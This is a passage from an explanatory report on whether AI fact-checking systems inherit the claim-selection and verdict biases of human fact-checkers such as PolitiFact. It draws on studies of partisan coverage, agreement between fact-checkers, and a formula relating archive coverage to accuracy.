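# Whether AI-assisted verification inherits the selection biases of human fact-checking

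## What fact-checkers and AI verifiers do, and how a bias could pass between them

Fact-checking means comparing a public claim with the evidence and publishing a verdict on it, in an article called a fact-check. Newsrooms have long checked their own articles before printing them, but the organisations discussed here check what other people say, from heads of government to anonymous social media users. The first such organisations appeared in the United States in the early 2000s, and the practice spread to many other countries in the 2010s. Examples include PolitiFact and FactCheck.org in the United States and Full Fact in Britain.

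An AI verifier is a system that uses a language model to do a version of a fact-checker's job. It takes a claim and returns a verdict, with or without searching for evidence first. It can handle far more claims than any newsroom, so it is an obvious candidate for checking the many that fact-checkers never reach.

Many AI verifiers depend on an archive of existing fact-checks, which they search or were trained on. That archive is uneven because fact-checkers examine only a small share of public claims and do not choose them at random. If a verifier works well only on the kinds of claims fact-checkers have already covered, it will help least with the topics, speakers and languages that most lack human fact-checking. Whether and how this happens depends on how both fact-checkers and verifiers work.

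### From public claim to published fact-check

Fact-checking begins with monitoring. At Full Fact, one staff member follows senior politicians' broadcast interviews each morning while colleagues on a rota go through newspapers, websites and social media, according to its account of how it chooses claims (Full Fact, 2025). FactCheck.org concentrates on national politics. Its staff review material that includes transcripts of the Sunday talk shows, television advertisements and virtually every public remark by the president, according to its page *Our Process* (2025). Software lets these teams cover more material. Full Fact's monitoring tools, used by more than 40 fact-checking organisations, process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, according to its article *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025).

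Very little of this material ends in a fact-check. Full Fact produced just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in all of 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). The comparison is loose, since many sentences contain nothing to check and the tools also serve other newsrooms, but the gap is still very large.

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check mostly by news judgement. Full Fact would rather check the Prime Minister on national radio than a councillor on local radio, and it gives weight to claims that are often repeated or could do harm. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists questions for its reporters, including whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it "seem[s] misleading or sound[s] wrong", and whether others are likely to repeat it. PolitiFact tries to check both US parties without keeping count, and more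 often checks the one in power. FactCheck.org aims to spend equal time reviewing Republicans and Democrats, but drops a statement if the speaker's evidence shows it to be accurate. *Fact checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) proposed a more formal method, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. They ask whether a claim creates a substantively false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a specific harm, and whether those people have the means and motive to act on it.

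These rules all make sense for a small newsroom, but they also make the archive less representative of public speech. It overrepresents prominent speakers and viral claims and underrepresents true statements.

In *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking*, Holan (2022) told reporters to research a claim by first asking the speaker for evidence, then looking for earlier fact-checks of the claim, and only then turning to web searches, specialised databases, experts and books. Human fact-checkers therefore also reuse old fact-checks, but a PolitiFact reporter uses the earlier article to find sources and then confirms those sources independently.

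Fact-checkers give their verdict last. PolitiFact rates claims on its Truth-O-Meter, which runs from True to Pants on Fire. Other organisations use their own scales, and some fact-checks offer a long explanation without a one-word rating. Editors check the draft before publication. At FactCheck.org, four people who did not report or write the story usually review it.

ClaimReview is a short piece of code that publishers add to a fact-check so that computers can easily tell it from other articles. It identifies the claim, the organisation that checked it and the rating. The sample code in Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview)* gives the rating both as a number on a scale and as a word, "False". Poynter (2025), the American journalism institute that owns PolitiFact, put the number of fact-checks with this markup at more than 250,000. Google used the markup to show claims and verdicts in its search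 results until June 2025, when it began to phase out the display. Google (2025) said it was dropping this and several similar features because they were little used, and that the ranking of pages would not change. Full Fact objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that the plainer results leave out the fact-checker's conclusion. Any search engine or AI developer can still read the markup, which is an open standard, and Poynter noted that some fact-checkers use it to give cues to chatbots.

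Fact-checking is a small field and has begun to shrink. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, an annual count by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, found 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, cite an estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year worldwide. Roughly in line with that estimate, Ryan (2025), in the previous Duke count, *2025 census*, found about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview markup in the first five months of 2025, a pace of about 91,000 a year. Not every organisation uses the markup.

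In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop paying US fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms. It kept paying fact-checkers in other countries, but its average share of fact-checking organisations' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations.

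The same survey found that fewer organisations were working on each topic it asked about. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year. The network could not tell whether tighter budgets or a deliberate change of scope caused the declines. Either way, the gaps in the archive change over time, and an AI verifier that relies on recent fact-checks has fewer to draw on for some subjects than it would have had in 2024.

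### From claim to machine verdict

Most AI verifiers identify a claim, retrieve evidence, and generate a verdict. This sequence predates large language models, and *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes it as the framework that still guides research. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) states the later steps formally. Given a claim c and a collection of documents D, the system retrieves the K documents in D most relevant to c. It then uses c and those documents to predict one of three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient.

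The claim may come from a person typing into a chatbot or from a program that extracts it from a speech or a post. If it makes several assertions, the language model can split it into sub-claims before looking for evidence, as it does in the pipeline from *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). For example, "Crime doubled after the mayor cut the police budget" makes one assertion about crime and another about a budget, and a search might find good evidence on only one of them.

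The system then searches a collection D, which may be the open web, Wikipedia, scientific papers or a database of fact-checks. The choice of collection largely determines how much the system relies on earlier human work. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, a program gives the retrieved documents to the model, which answers from them. Some pipelines deliberately favour fact-checks in the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes one that assembles evidence for an experiment. It sends the text of each claim to a search service and prioritises fact-checking articles among the results. A language model then deletes every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict, so that the model under test cannot simply copy it, but the remaining evidence is still what a fact-checker chose to collect.

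When the archive already holds a fact-check of the same claim, much of the job is claim matching, which means recognising that a new sentence and an old one make the same claim. Full Fact built a tool for this to catch politicians and newspapers repeating claims it has already checked. The tool converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The closer two vectors are in direction, the more similar the sentences should be. This method alone often confused different people or places, so Full Fact added one component that recognises names and another that tags parts of speech, then trained a neural network to predict how likely two sentences are to match.

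The model bases its verdict on the retrieved text and what it retains from training. An outside observer usually cannot tell which of the two determined the verdict, which makes a bias harder to trace to its source.

A verifier can also abstain when it lacks the evidence for a verdict. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a verifier that searches the web and scholarly papers and may answer "uncertain". On 95 claims, it gave 87 correct verdicts and 2 wrong ones, and abstained on the other 6. Five of those 6 were in the category with less reliable sources. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that abstentions will tend to fall on claims that no reliable source has written about.

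### Selection bias and verdict bias

People who call fact-checkers biased may mean selection bias or verdict bias. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the claims fact-checkers examine and the claims people make. Verdict bias is a systematic lean in how fact-checkers rate the claims they choose.

Suppose two parties each make 100 false claims. If fact-checkers examine 40 from one party and 10 from the other, and rate all 50 correctly, there is selection bias but no verdict bias. If they examine 25 from each but call one party's exaggerations "false" and the other's "half true", there is verdict bias but no selection bias.

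A tally of published verdicts cannot separate the two, and even a count of checked statements is weak evidence about selection. Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota site, found that PolitiFact had checked 191 statements by current or former Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones. These similar counts would be evidence of balance only if both parties had made similar numbers of claims worth checking. Unequal counts are just as hard to interpret, because PolitiFact, according to Holan (2018) in *PolitiFact is not biased*, tends to check more statements from a person or party that makes more inaccurate ones. Measuring coverage, the share of a group's claims that have been fact-checked, requires a count of all the claims the group made, which hardly anyone has.

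Selection bias and verdict bias affect an AI verifier differently. Selection bias leaves gaps in the archive, so the verifier can't find a fact-check on some subjects. Verdict bias adds slanted verdicts to the archive, which the verifier may repeat. More primary evidence would help where fact-checks are missing, but not where the verifier finds a slanted one and relies on it.

### Five routes from the archive to the machine

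In this report, an AI verifier inherits a bias if uneven human fact-checking causes it to cover some groups of claims less, or judge them less accurately, than others. This could happen through the choice of claims to check, the archive the verifier searches, its training data, the labels researchers use to score it, or how it responds when a search finds nothing.

A person or a program must first choose which claims a verifier examines. Full Fact's software scores each claim it picks up for check-worthiness, an estimate of how much the claim deserves a fact-checker's time, and shows staff the top scorers each morning. If developers train such a score on the claims that fact-checkers chose in the past, new claims that resemble the old ones will score higher. The verifier would then leave unexamined the same parts of public debate that fact-checkers did, even if it never made a mistake.

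Bias can pass most directly through the archive of past fact-checks that an AI verifier searches, because the verifier gets a professional's research only for claims that have a matching fact-check. Retrieval can also make the imbalance worse. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that models searching for existing fact-checks ranked some claims highly regardless of their relevance, so that heavily covered topics such as COVID-19 and Ukraine dominated the top results. The verifier may therefore miss a fact-check on a rarer subject even when one exists.

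A model may also have learned fact-checks during training, and can then reproduce a verdict without searching. Fact-checks have been easily available to developers. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 96.4% of organisations had no paywall on any of their fact-checks, and 62.8% did not block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect text, while 14.6% said they did. The survey does not show that any particular model learned from fact-checks, but because a model could have, removing them from search results would not be enough to rule out their influence.

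Fact-checkers' labels can carry bias into the tests used to measure AI verifiers. To test language models, Saju and colleagues combined an existing dataset with recent fact-checks from a public feed of ClaimReview data. They kept sources recognised by the International Fact-Checking Network or the Duke Reporters' Lab and removed claims that depended on images or video. They also excluded languages with fewer than 100 claims, which removed those with the least fact-checking. Then they translated each organisation's ratings into five categories, so that "pants on fire!" became False and "half-true" became Partly False/Misleading. The resulting dataset of 61,514 claims in 30 languages was broad by the standards of the field, but fact-checkers had selected every claim in it. A model that scores well on such a test agrees with fact-checkers about the claims they chose. If their ratings are biased,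 a model that shares the bias will look more accurate than one that doesn't, and developers who tune their systems to the score will build in the bias.

A verifier that finds no relevant evidence can abstain, fall back on its training, or treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the claim is false. *LLMpedia* (2026), which used a language model to verify large numbers of statements, guarded against the last of these by instructing the model never to count missing evidence as refutation. Without that rule, a naive model treated "the evidence does not mention this" as "the evidence contradicts this" and judged too many claims false. A verifier with that fault would wrongly reject true claims most often where fact-checkers and journalists had written least.

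Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of claims when it had no outside knowledge, and cites earlier work in which ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8%. In tests by Saju and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of claims and the smallest Llama 3.1 model about 10%. These models are all old now, and the studies gave them different instructions. The spread suggests that how a verifier handles unchecked claims depends largely on its design.

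### How coverage turns into accuracy

A simple formula shows when uneven coverage produces uneven accuracy. For a group g of claims, such as those on one topic or in one language, the verifier's overall accuracy is

A_g = c_g × a_covered + (1 − c_g) × a_uncovered

where c_g is the group's coverage, a_covered is the verifier's accuracy on claims that have a fact-check, and a_uncovered is its accuracy on claims that have none.

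Take an invented case. Fact-checkers have covered 60% of the claims in one group and 10% in another, and the verifier is right 90% of the time with a fact-check and 60% of the time without. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 for the well-covered group and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63 for the other. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap in general:

A_1 − A_2 = (c_1 − c_2) × (a_covered − a_uncovered)

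The gap here is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. It exists only if coverage is uneven and the verifier does better on covered claims. If the verifier were good enough at finding primary sources to reach 85% without a fact-check, the gap would fall to 0.025, even though the archive's coverage would be as uneven as before.

The formula uses the same two accuracies for both groups, so it assumes that their claims are equally hard. In real groups, difficulty can differ. For example, claims about published unemployment figures are easier to settle than claims about a secret negotiation, whether or not anyone has already checked them. The table adds two more invented cases in which one group's claims are harder than the other's.

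| Invented case | Group | Coverage | Accuracy with a fact-check | Accuracy without | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard claims, uneven coverage | 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| | 2 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Equal coverage, group 2 harder | 1 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| | 2 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Uneven coverage, group 1 harder | 1 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| | 2 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

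If both groups have equal coverage but group 2 has harder claims, an accuracy gap of 0.14 appears that fact-checkers' choices did not cause. If the well-covered group has the harder claims, the help it gets from fact-checks barely shows in the totals. So a difference in accuracy between two languages or two parties is not by itself evidence that the verifier inherited fact-checkers' selection bias, and equal accuracy does not rule it out.

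A verifier's measured accuracy depends on how one counts abstentions. Yang's verifier scores 91.6% if abstentions count as failures and 97.8% if only answered claims count. A verifier that abstained whenever it found no fact-check could be equally accurate for every group on the claims it answered, yet leave most of the poorly covered group's claims unanswered.

The formula also shows a weakness of tests that take their claims from the archive. Every claim in such a test has a fact-check, so coverage is 100% for every group and the term for uncovered claims is zero. Unless the testers hide the fact-checks, they measure only a_covered.

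Differences in difficulty can also mislead within a single group. Fact-checkers prefer prominent, verifiable claims, which are likely to have plenty of other evidence online. Suppose that in the first invented case the verifier would still get 75% of the covered claims right if every fact-check were deleted. Accuracy would then fall to 0.69 in the well-covered group and 0.615 in the other. Half of the original gap of 0.15 would remain, so the fact-checks accounted for only the other half. To measure their effect, a researcher has to test a verifier on the same claims with and without the fact-check, either by withholding it from the search or by asking once before it is published and again afterwards.

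## Which politicians and claims US fact-checkers choose

Most research on what fact-checkers choose concerns PolitiFact, and the best-known complaint about PolitiFact is that it rates Republicans false more often than Democrats. The political scientist Eric Ostermeier made that complaint in a 2011 Smart Politics article. He found that over 13 months PolitiFact checked nearly equal numbers of statements from the two parties' officeholders, but rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones.

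Ostermeier assumed for the sake of argument that the ratings were fair, and asked how PolitiFact had picked the statements. Its editor at the time, Bill Adair, had said on television that "we choose to check things we are curious about", and that his staff check a politician or talk show host they think is wrong. Ostermeier found it odd that this method produced harsher ratings for Republicans when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for almost the whole period. He also found a much smaller gap outside elected office. Among officeholders, 53% of Republican statements and 25% of Democratic ones fell into the three lowest ratings, compared with 50% for conservatives and 41% for liberals among commentators and ideological groups.

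The officeholder figures may mean that Republicans said more false things, or that PolitiFact picked out more of the false things they said. In 2009 the political scientist John Sides tallied a few dozen verdicts on healthcare claims, and Republicans' claims landed in the bottom two categories nearly three times as often as Democrats' did. He concluded that opponents of the healthcare reform had been more dishonest, the Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Ostermeier found a similar ratio but suspected that it came from how PolitiFact selected claims. George Mason University's Center for Media and Public Affairs examined 100 fact-checks from President Obama's second term and found that 32% of Republican claims and 11% of Democratic claims received one of the two worst ratings, Poynter reported. PolitiFact replied that it rates specific claims and does not try to measure which party tells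 more falsehoods.

### Why the share of false verdicts cannot settle the question

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements, and 100 of each party's statements are false. Fact-checkers examine 50 false and 10 true statements from the first party, and 20 false and 10 true statements from the second. They rate all 90 correctly. They therefore rate 83% of the first party's checked statements false and 67% of the second's, although 10% of each party's statements were false. The whole gap arises because fact-checkers examined half of the first party's false statements and only a fifth of the second's.

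Selection can also hide a real difference. If the first party had made 200 false statements and fact-checkers had examined 20 of them along with 10 true ones, the published share of false statements would be 67% for both parties, even though the first made them twice as often.

The general relation is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of false statements for each true one:

odds of "false" among checked statements = odds of "false" among all statements × selection ratio

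The selection ratio is the chance that fact-checkers examine a false statement divided by the chance that they examine a true one. In the first example, each party makes 100 false statements and 900 true ones, so the odds that a statement is false are 1/9. The selection ratio is (50/100) ÷ (10/900) = 45 for the first party and (20/100) ÷ (10/900) = 18 for the second. Multiplying each ratio by 1/9 gives false-to-true odds of 5 and 2 among published fact-checks, which match the counts of 50 to 10 and 20 to 10.

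A tally of verdicts gives only the product of a party's odds of speaking falsely and its selection ratio (how much more likely fact-checkers are to check its false statements than its true ones). In Ostermeier's data, 74 of 191 Republican statements and 22 of 179 Democratic ones received the two worst ratings, so the Republican odds of such a rating were about 4.5 times the Democratic odds. Republicans' odds of speaking falsely could have been 4.5 times as high, with the same selection ratio for both parties, or the parties could have been equally truthful, with a selection ratio 4.5 times as high for Republicans. Republicans could also have had three times the odds of speaking falsely and 1.5 times the selection ratio.

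To separate the two factors, a researcher needs to know about the statements that nobody checked. In its coverage of PolitiFact's response to Ostermeier, the Minnesota news site MinnPost (2011) argued that proving selection bias would require showing that fact-checkers pursue Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones, which would take a lot of work and some subjective judgement. Politicians are much easier to count than statements, because there is a complete list of members of Congress, including those no fact-checker has ever checked.

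### Which members of Congress PolitiFact checks

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's fact-checks of every member of Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021. Most of the 2,170 counts, one per member per year, were zero. Earlier critics had often looked only at politicians PolitiFact had checked, so their samples could not show whom it passed over.

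They then used linear regression to estimate how much difference party makes between otherwise similar members. Their controls included whether a member was a leader (they counted anyone who had run for president in 2016 or 2020), how many Associated Press articles mentioned the member, and the member's years in Congress. They also controlled for the member's Facebook followers, number of posts, how toxic the posts were and how often the posts linked to low-quality news sites.

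Republicans received an estimated 0.033 more fact-checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.094 to 0.160. Adding controls for state and year barely changed the estimate. Leaders received about two more fact-checks a year, and members with more press coverage also received more.

The average member received only 0.38 fact-checks a year, so the interval is wide in relative terms. Its upper end would mean extra fact-checks for Republicans equal to about 40% of that average, and its lower end would mean a shortfall of about 25%. The results therefore make a doubling of scrutiny for ordinary Republican members very unlikely, but they are consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

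Because the regression controls for links to unreliable sites, if Republicans linked to more of these sites and PolitiFact checked them more for that reason, it would attribute the extra fact-checks to the links. That is reasonable for testing whether fact-checkers single out Republicans because of their party, but the archive would still contain more fact-checks of Republicans. In the raw counts, however, Greene and colleagues also found little sign of extra attention to Republicans, and the most-checked members were Democrats.

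PolitiFact checked some members of Congress far more than others. One fifth of members received 90% of the fact-checks, and most received none. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont received more than all the members from 22 states combined. PolitiFact did not check a single member from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming in four years. Vermont, West Virginia and Wisconsin have 2.5% of the US population, but their members received 23% of the fact-checks. PolitiFact has state editions in West Virginia and Wisconsin, which may be part of the reason.

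The study covers only PolitiFact and does not examine whether it rates the two parties by the same standard. It also counts how often PolitiFact checked each politician, but not which of their statements it chose. A fact-checker could examine ten statements from each of two senators, taking one senator's most doubtful remarks and the other's safest, and the counts would still be equal.

The study also excludes presidents, although they attract a large share of fact-checkers' attention. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. By comparison, the average in Greene and colleagues' data implies about 820 fact-checks, with any rating, for all of Congress over four years.

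Fact-checkers' concentration on a few famous people may matter more for AI verifiers than party does. Greene and colleagues warn that a claim-evaluation tool built on PolitiFact data may be poor at judging the kinds of claims less prominent members make. A representative from Nebraska had no PolitiFact coverage in those years, so a verifier that relied on its archive would have needed other evidence to judge that representative's claims, unless someone better known had made the same claim. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers also check a random sample of members, balanced by state and seniority, and publish the statements they considered as well as those they checked. Both steps would also give researchers some of the information they lack about unchecked claims.

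### Speakers and the people they mention

Researchers can also look for partisan patterns by counting the people statements are about. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for investigating internet rumours, had checked between 2008 and 2023. They searched the text for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians and found at least one in about a quarter of the statements. They then compared the statements rated false with those rated true, counting "half true" as false.

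The odds of mentioning mainly Democrats were 88.1% higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mentioning mainly Republicans were 26.5% lower. The analysis controlled for the year, the individual fact-checker, the length of the statement and the time left until the next election. These results seem at first to contradict Ostermeier's figures, in which Republicans did worse.

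Counts of speakers and counts of mentions can give different results because the person named in a statement is often its target, not its author. If a Republican senator makes a false accusation against Joe Biden and PolitiFact checks it, it is a false statement by a Republican in a count of speakers and a false statement about a Democrat in a count of mentions. If fact-checkers examined many such attacks, Republicans would look bad as speakers in their archive, and Democrats would appear often in false claims.

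Chuai and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining the names with a list of words that express anger, contempt or disgust. They counted hostile language in a statement about Democrats as favouring Republicans, and vice versa. By this measure, false statements slightly favoured Republicans on average, and true ones slightly favoured Democrats. The method is crude because a word list cannot identify the target of the anger. By the same measure, false statements by Democratic politicians were about as hostile to Republicans as those by Republican politicians were to Democrats.

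In the same dataset, Chuai and colleagues identified a Republican or Democratic politician as the source of 13,693 PolitiFact statements, and 59% of these came from Republicans. However, the pattern in mentions remained when they controlled for the speaker's party, so attacks by Republican politicians cannot fully explain it. Social media posts probably contribute, because fact-checkers examine many of them and find very few to be true. Of the 4,335 statements tagged as Facebook fact-checks, 4,009 were false.

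The 59% figure is compatible with the finding that PolitiFact checks members of Congress from both parties at similar rates. Greene and colleagues compared sitting members of similar prominence over four years, while Chuai and colleagues counted politicians of every kind over 15 years, with no adjustment for prominence. Both results would follow if PolitiFact paid great attention to a few very prominent Republicans outside Congress, above all Trump. The figures on mentions are compatible with both counts, because they compare false with true statements inside the archive and do not measure how often fact-checkers examine anyone. Almost equal numbers of statements mentioned mainly Republicans (4,403) and mainly Democrats (4,455).

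Like Ostermeier's tally, this study cannot separate the effect of fact-checkers' choices from differences in what people say. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry could arise because fact-checkers prefer certain targets or because the political right produces more viral misinformation. To decide between these explanations, they would need a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation, which does not exist.

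A model trained on such an archive could learn misleading shortcuts. If it is given each statement's speaker, it might learn to treat a Republican speaker as a sign of falsehood. If it is given only the text, it might learn to treat a Democrat's name in the statement as a sign of falsehood. These shortcuts would push its verdicts in opposite partisan directions, separately from any political lean it picked up elsewhere.

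### What an impartial fact-checker would publish

In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) tried to infer fact-checkers' motives from what they publish. They began with PolitiFact's record from January 2009 to January 2013, when it was the main political fact-checker in the United States. In that period, PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements from Republicans and 1,200 from Democrats, and rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse.

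The model is a game between two politicians, L and R, a fact-checker, and voters. On any issue, at least one politician has a true fact, and a politician without one can admit it or invent a false fact. When both present a fact, the fact-checker can examine only one of the two facts. Voters then see the result and choose a winner. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and suffers a "shame cost", which stands for damage to reputation.

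Suppose first that the fact-checker is impartial and wants only to catch falsehoods. If R's facts were more likely to be false, the fact-checker would always examine R. But then R would stop inventing facts, and the fact-checker would do better to examine L. The game settles only when both politicians are equally likely to be presenting a false fact:

q_L × f_L = q_R × f_R

Here q is the probability that a politician lacks a true fact, and f is the probability that a politician who lacks one makes up a fact.

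For example, suppose R lacks a true fact 40% of the time and L 30% of the time, and the shame cost is a tenth of the value of winning. L then always invents a fact when it lacks one, and R does so three times out of four, so each presents a false fact on 30% of issues. The fact-checker examines R about 71% of the time but finds the same share of falsehoods on both sides. An impartial fact-checker in this model may therefore check one party much more than the other, but it can't find, as PolitiFact did, that a higher share of that party's statements are false.

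In the model, a bias in either direction could produce PolitiFact's lopsided record. The first possibility is a mild preference for catching Democrats, which a fact-checker might have if its readers lean left and hear more Democratic claims. Democrats respond by becoming more careful, so fewer of their checked statements turn out to be false. The ratio of the Republican to the Democratic share of checked statements that are false equals the value the fact-checker places on catching a Democrat relative to a Republican. PolitiFact's figures would therefore imply that it values catching a Democrat about 23% more (0.69 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.23). This explanation also requires a low shame cost and Republicans who more often lack a true fact. The second possibility is a strong bias in favour of Democrats, where the fact-checker wants to expose Republicans' false claims and confirm Democrats' true ones.

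The mathematical case against impartiality is weaker than it appears because it relies on politicians adjusting what they say to the risk of a fact-check, and the average member of Congress faced one PolitiFact check every two and a half years. The model also assumes that fact-checkers can't search a politician's claims for those most likely to be false, but Adair described PolitiFact's method as close to this. An impartial fact-checker who could do this would keep checking each party until the most doubtful unchecked claims from both looked equally likely to be false. The last claims checked from each party would then be about equally likely to be false, but if one party made more blatantly false claims, a larger share of all its checked claims would be false.

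### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

The research above mostly takes fact-checkers' ratings as given, but Uscinski and Butler (2013) challenged them in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions about events that haven't happened yet. In their view, these practices rest on the mistaken assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate.

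Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler's own evidence suffered from selection bias, because they had drawn examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She also argued that agreement among fact-checkers was a sign of accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political biases could explain the agreement just as easily.

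Later work supports part of the original complaint. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (2021), Nieminen and Sankari examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles and judged that PolitiFact generally did well. But in 279 of the articles, about a third, PolitiFact gave one rating to a statement that made several claims. A model trained on such a rating gets no direct information about which of the claims was false.

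The earliest figures for agreement among fact-checkers are very high. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers claims in political advertisements that at least two of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post's Fact Checker examined. There were 53 such claims in 2008 and 97 in 2012, and the rate of agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of organisations.

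Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, made a much larger comparison. They used software to match similarly worded claims in 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles published between January 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%, had a match at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these and different ratings to 228. The researchers then read those 228 to find out why.

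| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses finer categories, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes rated the claim unproven, and PolitiFact rated it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The two organisations contradicted each other only once, on whether Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. They interpreted the word "anyone" in one of his columns differently.

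One contradiction in 749 is impressive, but a stricter definition of contradiction would give a higher count. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because members' office budgets had grown. Lee and colleagues count this as a difference in focus, but a program that compared only the labels would count it as a disagreement. Even after the researchers merged the ratings into "real" and "fake", about a quarter of the matched claims still had different labels.

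Agreement also varies with the subject. Lee and colleagues describe a comparison by Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) in which three US fact-checkers agreed about the existence of climate change but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism. Another study they review found that fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements in the middle of the scale.

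Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's ratings of Trump's statements as president with the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading claims he made in office. When both had examined a statement, they almost always agreed on whether it was false or misleading, and agreed moderately on how bad it was. The Post's database included 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact had found at least partly false. This overlap was much larger than in the comparison with Snopes, mainly because the Post tried to record every false claim, while PolitiFact chose the ones it considered newsworthy. Even so, the Post missed the remaining 22.6%. The researchers also looked at President Biden's first 100 days and found no sign that ideology explained the differences in selection.

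An AI verifier that searches several organisations' archives will cover more claims but will rarely find more than one verdict on the same claim. When it does find two matching verdicts, they may not be independent, because reporters look up earlier fact-checks of the same claim. For example, PolitiFact rated false a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack, and its article cited a Snopes fact-check from three days earlier that had called the claim unproven. If one article cites another and both reach the same verdict, a verifier that counted them as separate confirmations would be too confident.

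### How rarely fact-checkers rate a claim true

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that turn out to be at least partly wrong. Lee and colleagues found that 10.95% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 28.65% of Snopes's were "true" or "mostly true".

True verdicts seem to have become much rarer at PolitiFact over time, probably in part because it began to check many social media posts. In Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's data for 2009 to 2013, 31% of Republican statements and 44% of Democratic ones were rated true or mostly true. In Chuai and colleagues' data, which cover all of PolitiFact's statements from 2008 to 2023, the share was 27.5%, though the two datasets include different kinds of speakers.

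This shortage of true claims can make an AI verifier look better than it is. If "half true" counts as false, a program that called every claim false would match 89% of the PolitiFact verdicts that Lee and colleagues examined. Now suppose a verifier correctly identifies 90% of false claims and 90% of true ones. In an archive where 89% of claims are false, about 99% of the claims it flags as false will be false. But if it checks the 1,000 statements of one of the invented parties, only 100 of which are false, it will flag 90 false statements and 90 true ones. Half of the statements it flags will be true, even though its ability to tell true statements from false ones hasn't changed.

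## Software that suggests which claims to check

Many fact-checkers now choose claims from a list that a program has sorted by check-worthiness. They are unlikely to check claims near the bottom, and so is an AI verifier that works down from the top of the same list.

To build most check-worthiness models, developers collect sentences that people have marked as worth checking or not, then train a classifier to predict the mark from the wording and sometimes the context. A new sentence's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that people would mark it as worth checking. The scores therefore depend on what the people who marked the training sentences considered worth checking.

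### Whose judgement the model learns

ClaimBuster, developed in the mid-2010s, was the first system built to suggest which claims to check. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes its training data, 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. Paid participants labelled nearly all of them non-factual, unimportant factual or check-worthy factual. A factual sentence counted as check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it was true. "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" was unimportant, while a claim about a $10 trillion national debt was check-worthy.

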